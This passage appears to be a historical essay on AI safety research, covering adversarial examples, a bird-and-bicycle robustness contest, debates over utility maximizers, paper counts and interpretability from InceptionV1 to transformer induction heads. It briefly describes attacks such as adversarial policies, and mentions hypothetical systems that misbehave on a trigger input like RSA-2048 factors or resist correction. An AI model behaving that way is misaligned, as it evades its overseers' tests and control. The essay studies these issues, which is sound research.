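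In Hubinger's scheme, a person must estimate the second probability without any examples, with help from the model itself and from tools for looking inside it. He concluded that the approach had little chance of working without much better transparency, and that the hardest requirement was for a capable model to exist that could be shown to be acceptable. He named *Activation Atlases* as an example of research that might help, but did not know whether its techniques would scale.

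By inspecting InceptionV1, researchers found that adding a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale made the network label it a shark. "A photograph of a grey whale that contains a baseball" is a good pseudo-input, but they learned how often such patches worked by pasting them into photographs. That method can't be used for inputs no one can construct, such as one containing the factors of RSA-2048. For those, researchers would have to estimate how often the network fails from its weights and activations alone.

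Hubinger also worked out how much reassurance ordinary testing can give about random failures. Let $p$ be the unknown chance of acceptable behaviour at each step, with every value of $p$ equally likely beforehand. After $n$ training steps without a failure, the chance of at least one failure in $m$ steps of real use is

$$1 - \int_0^1 (n+1)\,p^{\,n}\,p^{\,m}\,dp = \frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

After a million training steps without a failure, the risk of a failure is about 0.1% over a thousand steps of use and about one half over a million. The calculation assumes that training and use look exactly the same to the model. That assumption fails if the system behaves differently when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, or if an attacker picks the inputs.

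### Who would change only a few pixels?

Christiano and Hubinger treated adversarial examples as a model for rare disasters. Other researchers doubted that the standard experiments represented any real situation, even in computer security. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) examined the threat models that earlier papers had used to motivate their work and found most of them unrealistic.

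They mainly objected to the rule that an attacker may only make changes too small to notice. An attacker who wants to get a forbidden picture past a filter can usually submit any picture, and has no reason to start from a particular photograph or to hide the alteration. Sometimes the attacker only needs to find an ordinary picture that the classifier already gets wrong. A contributor who signed as Dan H summarized the paper in Shah's newsletter, and also reported its argument that a defence can reduce security if it lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs, because these are far more common than attacks.

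In Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures from 95.2% to 87.3% and raised accuracy under attack to 45.8%. If the undefended network gets every attacked picture wrong, the defended one makes fewer mistakes overall only when more than about 15% of pictures are attacked. Few real systems receive that many attacks, but a successful attack may do much more harm than an ordinary mistake, which would lower the threshold.

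Gilmer and colleagues wanted anyone who studied a set of rules for security reasons to give at least one example of a real system and a plausible attacker, and otherwise to present the work as basic research on machine learning. In the closing passage, which Boing Boing's *hot dog or not* (2019) reprinted, they wrote that errors found by an optimizer "are still just errors and are worth removing if possible".

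This criticism weakens the case for small-change defences as security products. It weakens Christiano's case less, because his doesn't depend on an attacker hiding what he is doing. Christiano wanted to know whether people can find and remove a system's worst mistakes by any method, and small pixel changes are one way to practise. But if methods that work for small changes fail for larger ones, practising on small changes misleads researchers. Dan H called the small-change problem a simplified first step, and welcomed a new contest that moved towards more realistic research without making the problem too hard.

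### Birds, bicycles and a 90-day wait

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed the contest two months after Gilmer and colleagues' paper. Christiano was one of the six people behind it, along with Goodfellow, who had also worked with Gilmer. The contest removed the limit on how much an attacker could change an image. To compensate, it gave the defender a very easy task and allowed it to decline to answer.

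A defender submits a program that looks at a picture and returns "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers may submit any picture, made by any method. At least three people judge each picture, and it counts only if all are certain that it shows a bird or a bicycle but not both. The object must be real, whole, unobstructed and at least half the size of the picture, so a painting of a bird or a bird riding a bicycle does not count. The defender loses if the program gives a picture that counts the wrong label. Abstaining on an attacker's picture carries no penalty.

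Defenders had to label at least 80% of a private set of ordinary images of birds and bicycles correctly, because otherwise the best program would be one that always abstained. Attackers received the program's code and weights. The first defence to remain unbroken for 90 days would win half of the prize money, and the other half would go to people who broke defences along the way.

Brown and Olsson (2018), in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, set the goal of "zero confident classification errors". This is close to Christiano's idea of acceptable behaviour, which allows a system to be useless on a strange input as long as it does no harm there. The choice of task also solved the specification problem, because people almost never disagree about whether a clear photograph shows a bird. They would agree less often on harder questions about what an AI system should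 do.

To show how little the usual rule covers, Brown and colleagues estimated what share of all possible ImageNet-sized pictures lies within a small change of a photograph in the ImageNet test set. They put it at no more than 1 in $10^{4494}$, though their formula gives a much smaller share, about 1 in $10^{47354}$. These figures make the rule look narrower than it is, because nearly all possible pictures are static that shows neither a bird nor a bicycle. A comparison with recognizable pictures would be more useful, but nobody knows how to count those.

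Before opening the contest, the organizers ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks. One searched for small changes to the picture without using gradients, another moved gradually along the boundary between the labels, and the third shifted and rotated the picture. The organizers warned that people could pass this stage without solving anything. To show this, they wrote a defence of a few lines that added random noise to the picture and reported only a yes or no for each label. It completely stopped the first two attacks by hiding the gradient, as other defences had.

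The contest's code repository lists the results. Each figure is the accuracy on the 80% of pictures for which the program was most confident.

| Defence for birds and bicycles | Ordinary pictures | Shifts and rotations | Gradient-free small changes | Boundary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network trained on ImageNet (September 2018) | 100% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| Hongyang Zhang and Xin Li (January 2019) | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
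| Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato (December 2019) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In April 2020 the organizers wrote that they were checking the last of these entries and preparing to launch the full contest. The repository, which now belongs to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, still describes the full contest as upcoming. According to Good First Issue's listing of the repository, updated in December 2025, the code hasn't changed since 17 September 2020. The contest seems never to have opened, and the organizers' pages don't explain why. The perfect score in the last row therefore shows that a network can withstand three known attacks on an easy task, but no one collected evidence on how long such a network would hold up against people free to send it any bird image they chose, which the contest was meant to test.

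## Did the utility-maximizer framing alone direct safety attention?

Paul Christiano's career doesn't fit a familiar story about AI safety, in which researchers spent the 2010s worrying about utility maximizers until language models turned out to be something else. In 2018 he helped design a contest about photographs of birds and bicycles, and he also wrote about capable systems that pursue goals nobody intended. But people tell the story in several ways, and some versions fit his career better than others.

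### What the critics say

On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander sorts the designs that early safety thinkers discussed into agents, which pursue a goal without further human help; genies, which carry out one order and wait for the next; and oracles, which answer questions. He writes that these thinkers spent the 2010s arguing over which design was safest. He was explaining *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by a writer called Janus, who argued that language models such as GPT are none of these.

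Others had complained earlier. Olah thought the safety community had accepted too readily that somebody had to build agents. In January 2020 Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, published his *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*. One commenter was surprised that alignment circles had given so little attention to supervised learning, the training on labelled examples that produces image classifiers, since it was by far the most common way to teach a system about human values.

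The claim that the utility-maximizer framing alone directed safety attention is much easier to refute than anything these critics wrote. None of them made that claim or blamed utility functions as such. Olah objected to agents, the commenter to the neglect of a training method, and Alexander to a list of designs that left out the one that was actually built.

The claim that the utility-maximizer framing alone directed safety attention is still worth testing, along with two weaker claims. The first is that the framing set the agenda of the alignment community, while machine learning researchers worked on images for their own reasons. That community was a fairly small group of people at a few institutes and on a few forums who wrote for one another about getting very capable AI to do what people want. The second claim is that safety researchers did study images, but the framing shaped why they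 thought this work mattered.

### Was it the only influence?

The best case that the utility-maximizer framing alone directed safety attention comes from an argument that makes the details of today's networks seem irrelevant. Suppose a system prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If it holds A, it will pay a cent to swap it for C, another cent to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It then has A again but has lost three cents, and anyone can repeat the trick. A powerful AI system presumably wouldn't let people drain its resources like this. Theorems in decision theory say, roughly, that an agent nobody can exploit in such ways chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility. Someone who accepts this may conclude that every capable enough system ends up as a maximizer, and that we can learn nothing about such systems by studying a network that labels dogs.

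Shah set out this argument in his review, together with an objection that had become well known by then. Let $h$ be the full history of what a system does, and define

$$U(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h \text{ is what the system would in fact do} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Every system maximizes this function, including a stone lying on the ground and InceptionV1 labeling a photograph. The theorems therefore don't distinguish systems that pursue goals from systems that don't. Shah thought the expectation of goal-directed AI rested instead on intuition and conceptual arguments, which he still found quite strong.

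So the theory never gave anyone a compelling reason to ignore classifiers, and several prominent safety researchers worked on them. In 2016 Dario Amodei, Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) describes it as an attempt to turn philosophical worries into technical problems that AI researchers could work on. Its running example is a cleaning robot, and most of its five problems concern agents that learn from reward, such as a robot that knocks over a vase because its reward doesn't penalise doing so. But one of the five, how a system should behave when its inputs differ from its training data, applies equally to classifiers. At least three of the six also worked on images. Olah had already helped to make DeepDream, Steinhardt went on to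 co-write an early paper on certified defences, and Christiano worked on the birds-and-bicycles challenge.

Some image papers, including *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, also gave safety as a reason for the work. OpenAI's 2017 post on adversarial examples called them a concrete AI safety problem that researchers could work on immediately. Many other image papers gave no such reason. Even the certified-defence paper that Steinhardt co-wrote cited the security of existing systems as its motivation, so a search for stated motives would miss some safety researchers and wouldn't identify most robustness researchers as safety researchers.

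People worried about advanced AI also funded robustness research. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, divided about $7 million from a donation by Elon Musk among 37 projects. One grant went to Percy Liang at Stanford for research on detecting failures and on robustness. Liang was later Steinhardt's co-author on certified defences. Open Philanthropy, which ran its AI grants as part of its programme on global catastrophic risks, gave Stanford $100,000 in 2018 for research on machine learning security by Dan Boneh and Florian Tramèr. In 2021 it gave Mądry's group at MIT about $1.4 million for work on adversarial robustness.

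A grant shows what the funder hoped for, but the recipient may have had different hopes. Safety funders also took up a line of research that had started without them. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples in 2013, before any of these grants, and many researchers were already working on robustness when the larger grants arrived.

Even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit most closely associated with utility maximizers, wrote about classifiers. MIRI worked mainly on the theory of ideal agents, but its 2016 agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, lists eight problems, two of them about learning to classify. One is how a system can notice that its training examples leave the right answer open, and ask a person instead of guessing. The other is how it can learn a cautious concept that leaves out strange borderline cases.

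MIRI's reasons for the second problem connected the two subjects. If an agent learns from examples what a burrito looks like and then has to make one, it will search for whatever object its classifier scores highest, which may not be something anyone would eat. Feature visualization does the same kind of search over images, and in its basic form it produces static. MIRI saw the classifier as one component of an agent, and thought the classifier's errors became dangerous once something else was optimizing against it.

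The utility-maximizer framing was therefore not the only influence on what safety researchers studied, and the exceptions are more than a few marginal cases. Arguments about maximizers may well have brought some of these people into safety work, but that doesn't settle what they chose to study once they joined the field.

### What did the alignment community attend to?

Shah's review is the best single piece of evidence that a focus on agents did set the alignment community's agenda. It covers public work on alignment from 2019 and some from 2018. He chose from about 500 articles and linked to more than 300. He says he "barely touched on" several areas, including interpretability and adversarial examples, mainly because he hadn't been following those fields and could not have summarized them well.

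The review does discuss image classifiers briefly. A few paragraphs on adversarial examples explain that classifiers pick up faint patterns that do predict labels, and that the field was moving away from tiny pixel changes as the only kind of attack. In the section on interpretability, its author lists several possible uses, says he hadn't kept up with the research, and suggests *Activation Atlases* as a place to start. Most of the review is about how to give an agent the right goal, limit its effects on the world, and supervise it when it is cleverer than its supervisors.

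Shah's selection rule explains part of this. He favoured articles with a conceptual point and mostly left out papers whose main result was a better score, since there is little to say about those in a yearly review beyond the number. Much of the literature on defending image classifiers consists of such papers. But the rule doesn't explain why he hadn't been following interpretability, where papers often had many ideas and few scores.

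Shah gave other reasons in *What's been happening in AI alignment?*, a talk based on the review. He said that adversarial examples seemed relevant to alignment, but he left them out of his diagram of the field because he couldn't see where they belonged. The diagram had places for problems such as stating what people want, and for what might happen if training produced a network that was itself searching for ways to reach some goal. Interpretability had no place of its own because Shah thought it would help with nearly everything. He reasoned that anyone who can see what a model is doing can give it better feedback and find its failures more easily.

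In a 2019 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 2)*, Shah said there was a huge amount of technical research on interpretability but not much from an alignment perspective. He had read Christiano's posts on applying adversarial training and verification to advanced AI, but knew of no one actively working on either with such systems in mind.

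That last remark reflects what people had written down as much as what they were doing. Olah was leading a team at OpenAI at the time. When Hubinger published *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* several months later, he wrote that Olah's thoughts on the subject hadn't really been recorded before and that he didn't think many others in the community had absorbed Olah's perspective. Someone who followed the forums closely in early 2019 could have missed the safety case for interpretability because people mostly made it in conversation.

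Researchers also applied the agent framing to systems that were not obviously agents. Shah's review describes a worry that an oracle, which only answers questions, might choose self-fulfilling predictions if it were trained for accuracy. That worry treats the oracle as a maximizer of its own score. Janus's complaint about language models makes more sense given the community's habit of asking what any system would do if it maximized its training objective.

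But people inside the community were already criticizing the strict idea of a utility maximizer. Besides the objection that the theorems prove too little, Shah's review includes a section on Eric Drexler's proposal, *Comprehensive AI Services*. Drexler expected advanced AI to arrive as many specialized services, each doing a bounded task with bounded resources, and he argued against building a single system that maximizes something over the long term. In the podcast, Shah said his doubts about long-term utility maximizers were one reason for his optimism. Hubinger's footnotes single out Drexler as an exception to the assumption that agents were the only path. By 2019, the agenda seems to have centred on agents even though Shah, its leading summarizer, doubted that they would be utility maximizers.

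There was also an argument for paying less attention to supervised learning. Shah wrote in the review that a system can only do better than the people who supply its data if it understands where they make mistakes, and nobody knew how to model people that precisely. Systems that imitated people were comparatively easy to imagine. Systems that surpassed their teachers were the difficult and frightening cases, and the impressive examples of those learned from reward. In his talk, Shah cited AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol, which no human player would have made. AlphaGo could find the move without anyone recognizing it as good because winning and losing at Go are perfectly defined. Image classifiers trained on human labels offered no comparable example.

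Shah read more of this literature than almost anyone, and he organized his account of the field around agents. But he was one person in a group that studied robots and reinforcement learning, which must have partly shaped his reading. A broader measure would be better if one existed.

### What paper counts measure

Several groups have counted AI safety papers, and their counts seem at first to contradict Shah's picture. Toner and Acharya of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, used a map that clusters the world's scientific papers by their citations of one another. They looked for research on interpretability, on robustness (to accidental failures as well as deliberate attacks) and on reward learning, in which a system learns its objective, usually from people, instead of having a programmer specify it.

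Toner and Acharya started with keywords, which gave them 42 clusters where at least 5% of papers used one of the terms and at least half of the papers were about AI. They read the titles of 20 to 30 papers in each and kept 13 clusters. Then they sampled papers from those and dropped every cluster in which fewer than 40% seemed relevant, which left eight clusters with 15,197 papers. The table shows the total for each area's clusters and an estimate of how many of those papers are on the topic. The estimate multiplies each cluster's size by the share they judged relevant, give or take ten percentage points.

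| Area | Papers in the clusters | Papers on the topic, estimated | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 6,154 | about 5,600 | Adversarial examples |
| Interpretability | 5,004 | about 4,200 | Methods for neural networks, extracting decision rules |
| Reward learning | 4,039 | about 2,500 to 2,900 | Robots learning from people |

The last row shows a range because Toner and Acharya give different shares for two of the reward-learning clusters in the main text than in an appendix. Either way, robustness and interpretability make up nearly three quarters of the papers in the eight clusters. A single cluster of 4,406 papers, almost entirely about adversarial examples, is larger than all three reward-learning clusters combined.

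These numbers are little evidence of what the alignment community, including Shah's colleagues, was reading, because Toner and Acharya sorted papers by topic. A paper about fooling a classifier counts the same whether its writers were worried about superintelligence or forged road signs. Toner and Acharya also warned that their clusters include work that isn't about safety and miss some that is. The most cited interpretability paper in the set, by a wide margin, is *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* by Zeiler and Fergus, which presents an early method for seeing what image classifiers respond to. Toner and Acharya suggested that European interpretability research may have grown partly because of the EU's 2016 privacy law, which some lawyers read as giving people a right to an explanation of automated decisions.

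The count of reward learning, the area closest to the utility-maximizer framing, has the same weakness. Much of this work is about robots that copy a demonstrated movement, and Toner and Acharya found it an awkward fit with AI safety. Some relevant work may also be in the clusters on ordinary deep reinforcement learning, which they excluded. So the count includes roboticists with no interest in alignment and probably misses some alignment researchers.

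Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, found a similar pattern with a different method. They searched three databases for papers from 1985 to 2019, using a separate query for each subfield, and adjusted the queries until about 90% of a sample was on topic. Interpretability contributed most to the field's growth. Value alignment and reward hacking had far fewer papers, although the alignment community discussed them often.

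"Classification" appears as a keyword in 2,089 of the papers Juric and colleagues collected, but not all of these studied networks like InceptionV1. Decision trees and fuzzy systems are also among the most common keywords, with around a thousand papers each, and the journal that published the most technical papers was *Expert Systems with Applications*. Many of the papers were older work on making predictions that people could follow. Juric and colleagues also pointed out that a considerable part of the interesting work on AI safety appeared only on preprint servers, in blogs, or in the comments under blog posts. MIRI had decided to keep most of its research private. The databases therefore covered the alignment community's writing least well.

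In 2020, two volunteers assembled a bibliographic database that avoids this problem but has the opposite one. They wanted research motivated by the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on a very large scale, and they left out papers that people would probably have written without that concern. They named adversarial examples as a topic they couldn't include in full. Their fullest coverage was of about 360 formal publications by safety-focused organizations from 2016 to 2020.

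This list is much closer to what the alignment community produced, but it isn't evidence that the community neglected image classifiers, because its rule about motive excludes many papers about them in advance. The rule is also hard to apply to a paper that doesn't state its motive. One robustness researcher objected that the list included a good deal of DeepMind's robustness work but left out nearly identical papers from universities, such as the one on randomized smoothing. The compiler added some of the missing papers, but said he expected to drop them at the next review, along with most of DeepMind's.

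A 2026 count covers 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract, using a narrow definition of AI safety under which general work on reliability and explanation was counted separately. Only 9 of 2,701 papers qualified as AI safety in 2019, and 26 of 3,669 in 2020. Adversarial robustness was the largest topic among the safety papers from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Over the whole period, 657 of the safety papers were on interpretability, 298 on adversarial robustness and 27 on the theory of agents.

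This doesn't prove that even in 2020 safety researchers cared more about robustness than about agents. The numbers for those years are tiny, and theorists of agency mostly didn't submit to these conferences. A conference count also leaves out the forum posts in which people argued about mesa-optimization or corrigibility.

Estimates of how much safety research concerned image classifiers range from a handful of papers to several thousand, depending on who decides what counts as safety. To settle what the alignment community focused on, someone would have to record what kind of system each of its forum posts and newsletters from 2015 to 2020 was about. The 2020 database includes some forum posts, but its compilers called their coverage of them haphazard and left them out of their main analysis.

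### Employers, tools and credit

Even if the community did focus mainly on agents, the utility-maximizer framing may not be the reason. Reinforcement learning had just produced some of the decade's most striking results, and many people expected it to lead to advanced AI. It also seemed to avoid the main expense of supervised learning, which was paying people to label examples, because agents could practise in simulation. Even a researcher who had never heard of utility functions could have decided in 2016 that agents were the systems to worry about.

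The utility-maximizer framing and the fashion for reinforcement learning supported each other. Someone who had read about utility maximizers would recognize one in an agent trained to collect as much reward as possible, although such an agent need not have reward as its goal, any more than a classifier need have low loss as its goal. Historians can't easily separate the two influences, since both would have led researchers to read the same work. The main exception is the work on ideal agents. MIRI studied decision theory and the problems that arise when an agent is part of the world it reasons about, and the theoretical framing explains this work better, since little of it came from the success of game-playing programs.

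Workplaces mattered on both sides, as Olah and Shah each studied the kind of systems their colleagues knew about. Olah worked at Google Brain before he joined OpenAI, and DeepDream, the activation atlases and much of feature visualization came out of Google, which had built the best image classifiers and had the computers to experiment on them. Shah was a student in a centre whose senior researchers, Stuart Russell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, worked on inferring what people want and on robots that interact with them.

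Safety researchers who wanted to run experiments turned towards images because of the tools available. InceptionV1 was public and easy to test. Olah also thought interpretability would suit researchers without much computing power, because they could study an existing network instead of training one. Nobody could run such experiments on a superintelligent agent, so work on that subject tended to become philosophy or mathematics.

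Academic credit favoured work on adversarial examples over interpretability. Hubinger reported that Olah thought machine learning departments hired and promoted people mainly for papers that set a benchmark record, or occasionally for theorems. Researchers could score attacks and defences against earlier ones, and certified defences supplied theorems. Explaining ten curve detectors produced neither a record nor a theorem. Toner and Acharya wondered whether the prestige of adversarial examples had drawn people away from related problems in robustness. If so, academic fashion shaped much of the work in an area that critics of the utility-maximizer framing might cite as their counterexample.

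Agents dominated the alignment community's agenda, as Olah, Shah and the commenter all noticed, and most image research came from people outside that community. The utility-maximizer framing was one of several causes, probably the main one at MIRI and a weaker one in places such as OpenAI. The alignment community and image researchers also overlapped, since Olah, Christiano and Steinhardt belonged to both groups.

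### Did it shape why image work seemed to matter?

One connection between utility maximizers and adversarial images is the idea of extreme selection, which Shah illustrated in his talk with basketball players. The average American man is about five feet ten inches tall, but most professional players are well over six feet because teams select hard for height. A powerful optimizer likewise selects hard among possible actions, so it should be expected to find unusual ones. Reasoning about what normally happens then offers no protection, and researchers have to ask about the worst that could happen. Adversarial examples were the one area of machine learning where people already studied worst cases by experiment.

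Some researchers went further and described the classifier's mistake as a failure to learn values. In the podcast, Shah repeated Ian Goodfellow's remark that people have preferences about how a program should label images, and that adversarial examples show nobody has managed to train a classifier that has learned even those. The review describes Ilyas and colleagues' result in similar terms. The classifiers did maximize accuracy, but people wanted them to do it using the features that people use. This is the standard worry about a misspecified objective, applied to image classification.

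The same habit appears in the plans for using these methods later. Christiano was most worried about malign failures, which an image classifier can't have. In his review, Shah proposed using the tool-assisted adversary on agents, to find situations in which they would resist correction. He also wrote that interpretability would be particularly useful if it could identify optimization inside a network. In each case, researchers would develop a method on systems without goals for later use on systems with goals.

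The framing fits other researchers' work much less well. Olah's hope of auditing a network before release applies to any system that may have learned something bad, whether or not it has a goal. His plan to build microscopes instead of agents uses the framing only to describe what to avoid. The framing is absent from Mądry and colleagues' paper and from Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's. Gilmer and colleagues asked robustness researchers to describe a plausible attacker, which is a computer security question unrelated to maximizers.

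### Image methods applied to agents

If image classifiers had been practice for studying agents, someone should have tried the methods on agents, and a few researchers did. The attack on the Pong-playing agent was an early example. Shah's review mentions that such attacks can also help show whether an agent has learned to play or has memorized one route through the game. A good score doesn't show this if people test the agent in the same environment they trained it in, as they often do.

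Adam Gleave and colleagues studied a different kind of attack in *Adversarial Policies* (2019). They argued that an attacker usually can't edit what an agent sees, but can act in the world the agent sees. They used simulated humanoid robots that earlier researchers had trained against one another in two-player games. In one game, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner's network and trained a new blocker by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for beating that runner. Training the blocker took less than 3% as many steps as training the runner.

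The new blocker never stood up, and won 86% of its games by lying on the ground in odd positions. The normal blocker, which tried to get in the way, won 47%. To find out whether the new blocker was winning physically or by confusing the runner, the researchers replaced the part of the runner's input that showed the blocker's movements with fixed values. The runner then did far better against the new blocker and worse against the normal one, so it had apparently been losing to the new blocker because of what it saw.

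The attack also worked better in games where the runner's observations of its opponent had more dimensions, as one would expect from Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that many small influences add up. The robots' input was a list of positions, speeds and forces rather than images, so the weakness isn't specific to vision. Agents inherited it from the trained networks that control them.

Interpretability work followed a year later. In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Jacob Hilton, working with Cammarata, Carter, Goh and Olah, studied an agent that plays CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and saws to reach a coin. A program generates new levels, so the agent can't just memorize one. Besides choosing moves, the network estimates how much reward to expect from the current position. Hilton and colleagues applied the method from *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*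 to this estimate. They could then see which objects the network had detected in a frame and whether each raised the estimate, as a coin did, or lowered it, as a saw did.

They used this to go through the agent's failures frame by frame. In one case, an obstacle had been briefly out of sight at the wrong time. They also found that the network sometimes responded to an object that wasn't there, which briefly threw off its estimate without changing what it did. Then they edited the weights by hand to make the agent blind to one kind of hazard. If they had read the network correctly, the edited agent should run into that hazard more often and otherwise play much as before, and it did. This is the same kind of test as removing the detector for right-facing dog heads in InceptionV1, but a better one, because the researchers could count how often the agent died.

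Feature visualization by gradient ascent, the basic tool for InceptionV1, gave poor pictures for this agent, so the researchers relied on pieces of real game frames instead. They proposed a general explanation, the diversity hypothesis, which holds that a network forms features people can interpret at a given level of abstraction only if its training data vary enough at that level. When they trained agents on fewer levels of the game, the agents did worse on new levels and their features became harder to interpret. The hypothesis may explain why Olah found so little meaning in networks that play Atari games, where the same screens keep recurring. If it is right, agents should also become easier to interpret as their training environments become richer, though results from one simple game are limited evidence.

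Neither project needed the utility-maximizer framing. Gleave and colleagues studied where a policy fails, and Hilton and colleagues studied what a policy had detected, and neither group had to decide whether the agent had a utility function. The theory assumes such a function, whereas researchers could read the CoinRun network's estimate of its reward directly and check it. The part of the framing that shaped why Christiano, Hubinger and sometimes Shah thought image models were worth studying was the fear of a capable agent with the wrong goal, and none of them needed that goal to be a fixed utility function. That fear was one of several motives for Olah, and it seems not to have motivated most of the people who built attacks and defences.

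## Which interpretability ideas carried over to language models?

About a year after the CoinRun study, Olah and a new group of colleagues published an account of how to read the weights of a language model, a network that predicts how a piece of text continues. A language model is a kind of classifier. It gives a score to each of about 50,000 pieces of text, called tokens, that could come next, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Its internal structure is very different from InceptionV1's, and researchers had to revise much of what they had learned from image networks.

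### The people and their working habits

By December 2021 Olah had left OpenAI for Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded that year. There he led the project described in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). His co-authors included Catherine Olsson and Tom Brown, who had announced the birds-and-bicycles contest in 2018, and Dario Amodei, who had worked with him on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The acknowledgements include Gabriel Goh and Nick Cammarata of the OpenAI circuits team.

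Neel Nanda, a core contributor to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, recorded a walkthrough of the paper after leaving Anthropic. He then led an interpretability team at Google DeepMind that later published sharp criticism of sparse autoencoders, a tool Anthropic favoured.

The team rebuilt its tools for text. OpenAI had made Microscope, a browser for image networks that shows the dataset examples that activate each neuron, and Anthropic has an internal version for text called Lexiscope. In a 2023 talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah said he was grateful that text lets a researcher edit a sentence and watch a neuron's activation change as they type.

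Researchers' working habits changed least in the move to language models. Anthropic published its interpretability articles in a series modelled on Distill's Circuits thread, with interactive diagrams and comments from other researchers. Olah reported in the comments that a bug in the team's code had caused an error in a diagram in the first article. The corrected diagram showed more interaction between parts of the network than the team had described.

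### Reading weights when both ends are words

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer reads these lists and adds its results to them. Elhage and colleagues call the running total the residual stream. Attention layers alternate with layers known as MLPs. Attention layers consist of heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. MLPs process each token separately and contain neurons much like those in an image classifier.

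Elhage and colleagues removed the MLP layers and studied models with two attention layers or fewer. GPT-3, by comparison, has 96 layers. With no layers at all, a model can only predict the next token from the current one, and its scores are

$$T = W_U W_E$$

where $W_E$ turns a token into its list of numbers and $W_U$ turns a list of numbers into scores. The best such a model can do is to learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

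Now add one attention head. Suppose that at the current token $d$ the head gives a share $A_{ds}$ of its attention to an earlier token $s$. It then changes the score of each possible next token $o$ by

$$A_{ds} \, \big(W_U W_O W_V W_E\big)_{os}$$

An attention head's weights $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it copies and how it writes the result. Combining them with the model's token embedding $W_E$ and unembedding $W_U$ gives the product $W_U W_O W_V W_E$. In InceptionV1, the connection between a lower feature $v$ and a higher feature $u$ was $u^\top W v$. Each entry of the product has the same form, with the source token as $v$ and the predicted token as $u$. Researchers didn't need synthetic images to interpret $u$ and $v$ in this case, because both represented words or parts of words.

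A second product, $W_E^\top W_Q^\top W_K W_E$, scores every pair of current and earlier tokens, and softmax turns those scores into the shares $A_{ds}$. Together the two tables describe rules of the form "if this token appeared earlier and that one is current, make a third token more likely". One head had learned to make "nes" more likely after "K" when "Israel" appeared earlier, as in "Knesset".

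Researchers can also use the tables to predict mistakes. A head that makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at" must also favour "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". This is because one table relates the earlier token to the current one and the other relates the earlier token to the prediction, so the head cannot represent a relation among all three. Researchers had also used activation atlases to predict mistakes, but here they needed only the weights.

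A curve detector's connection to a simpler one is a grid of 25 weights, which a person can take in at a glance, but each of these tables has 50,000 × 50,000, or 2.5 billion, entries. Elhage and colleagues could search for the largest entries, and they used a summary statistic to estimate that 10 of the 12 heads in one model mostly copied tokens. They thought they understood the one-layer model the way somebody understands a huge linear regression, knowing the algorithm but unable to hold the whole thing in their head.

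### An induction head, one token at a time

Two layers can do something that one layer can't. A head in the second layer can use what a head in the first layer has written, and the pairs that Elhage and colleagues found most interesting complete repeated sequences. They named the second member of such a pair an induction head. Take the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". A first-layer head copies each token's predecessor into the next position:

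| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | The | cat | sat | on | the | mat | . | The | cat |
| Copied from the position before | – | The | cat | sat | on | the | mat | . | The |

At position 9 the induction head compares the current token, "cat", with the bottom row and finds a match at position 3. If the match scores 6 and the other eight positions score 0, softmax gives position 3 $e^6/(e^6+8)$, or about 98%, of the attention. The head then copies the token at that position, "sat", by raising its score as the next token. Once the model has added "sat" to the text, the head finds a match at position 4 in the same way and raises the score of "on". If nothing matches, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and has almost no effect.

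A head in a one-layer model can only compare "cat" with the tokens themselves, so it would find the earlier "cat" and not the word that came after it. The two-layer version works for any token, including ones that have never appeared together. Elhage and colleagues tested this with a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the right places, even though the statistics of ordinary language could not have helped them. The InceptionV1 researchers used computer-drawn curves for a similar purpose, choosing inputs that isolate one explanation.

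Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, asked whether these heads explain how language models use the text they have already been given. Models predict later tokens better than early ones, and people exploit this when they put a few worked examples in a prompt. Olsson and colleagues measured this improvement as the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th. They trained or analysed 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters, and switched off individual heads more than 50,000 times.

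In every model with more than one layer, training showed a brief bump in the loss curve. During that bump the induction heads formed and most of the improvement in using context appeared. To test whether the two were connected, the team changed the design of some models so that a single layer could build an induction head. The key, the list that later tokens compare themselves with, became a mixture of the current token's key and the previous one's:

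$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + \big(1 - \sigma(\alpha)\big)\, k_{j-1}$$

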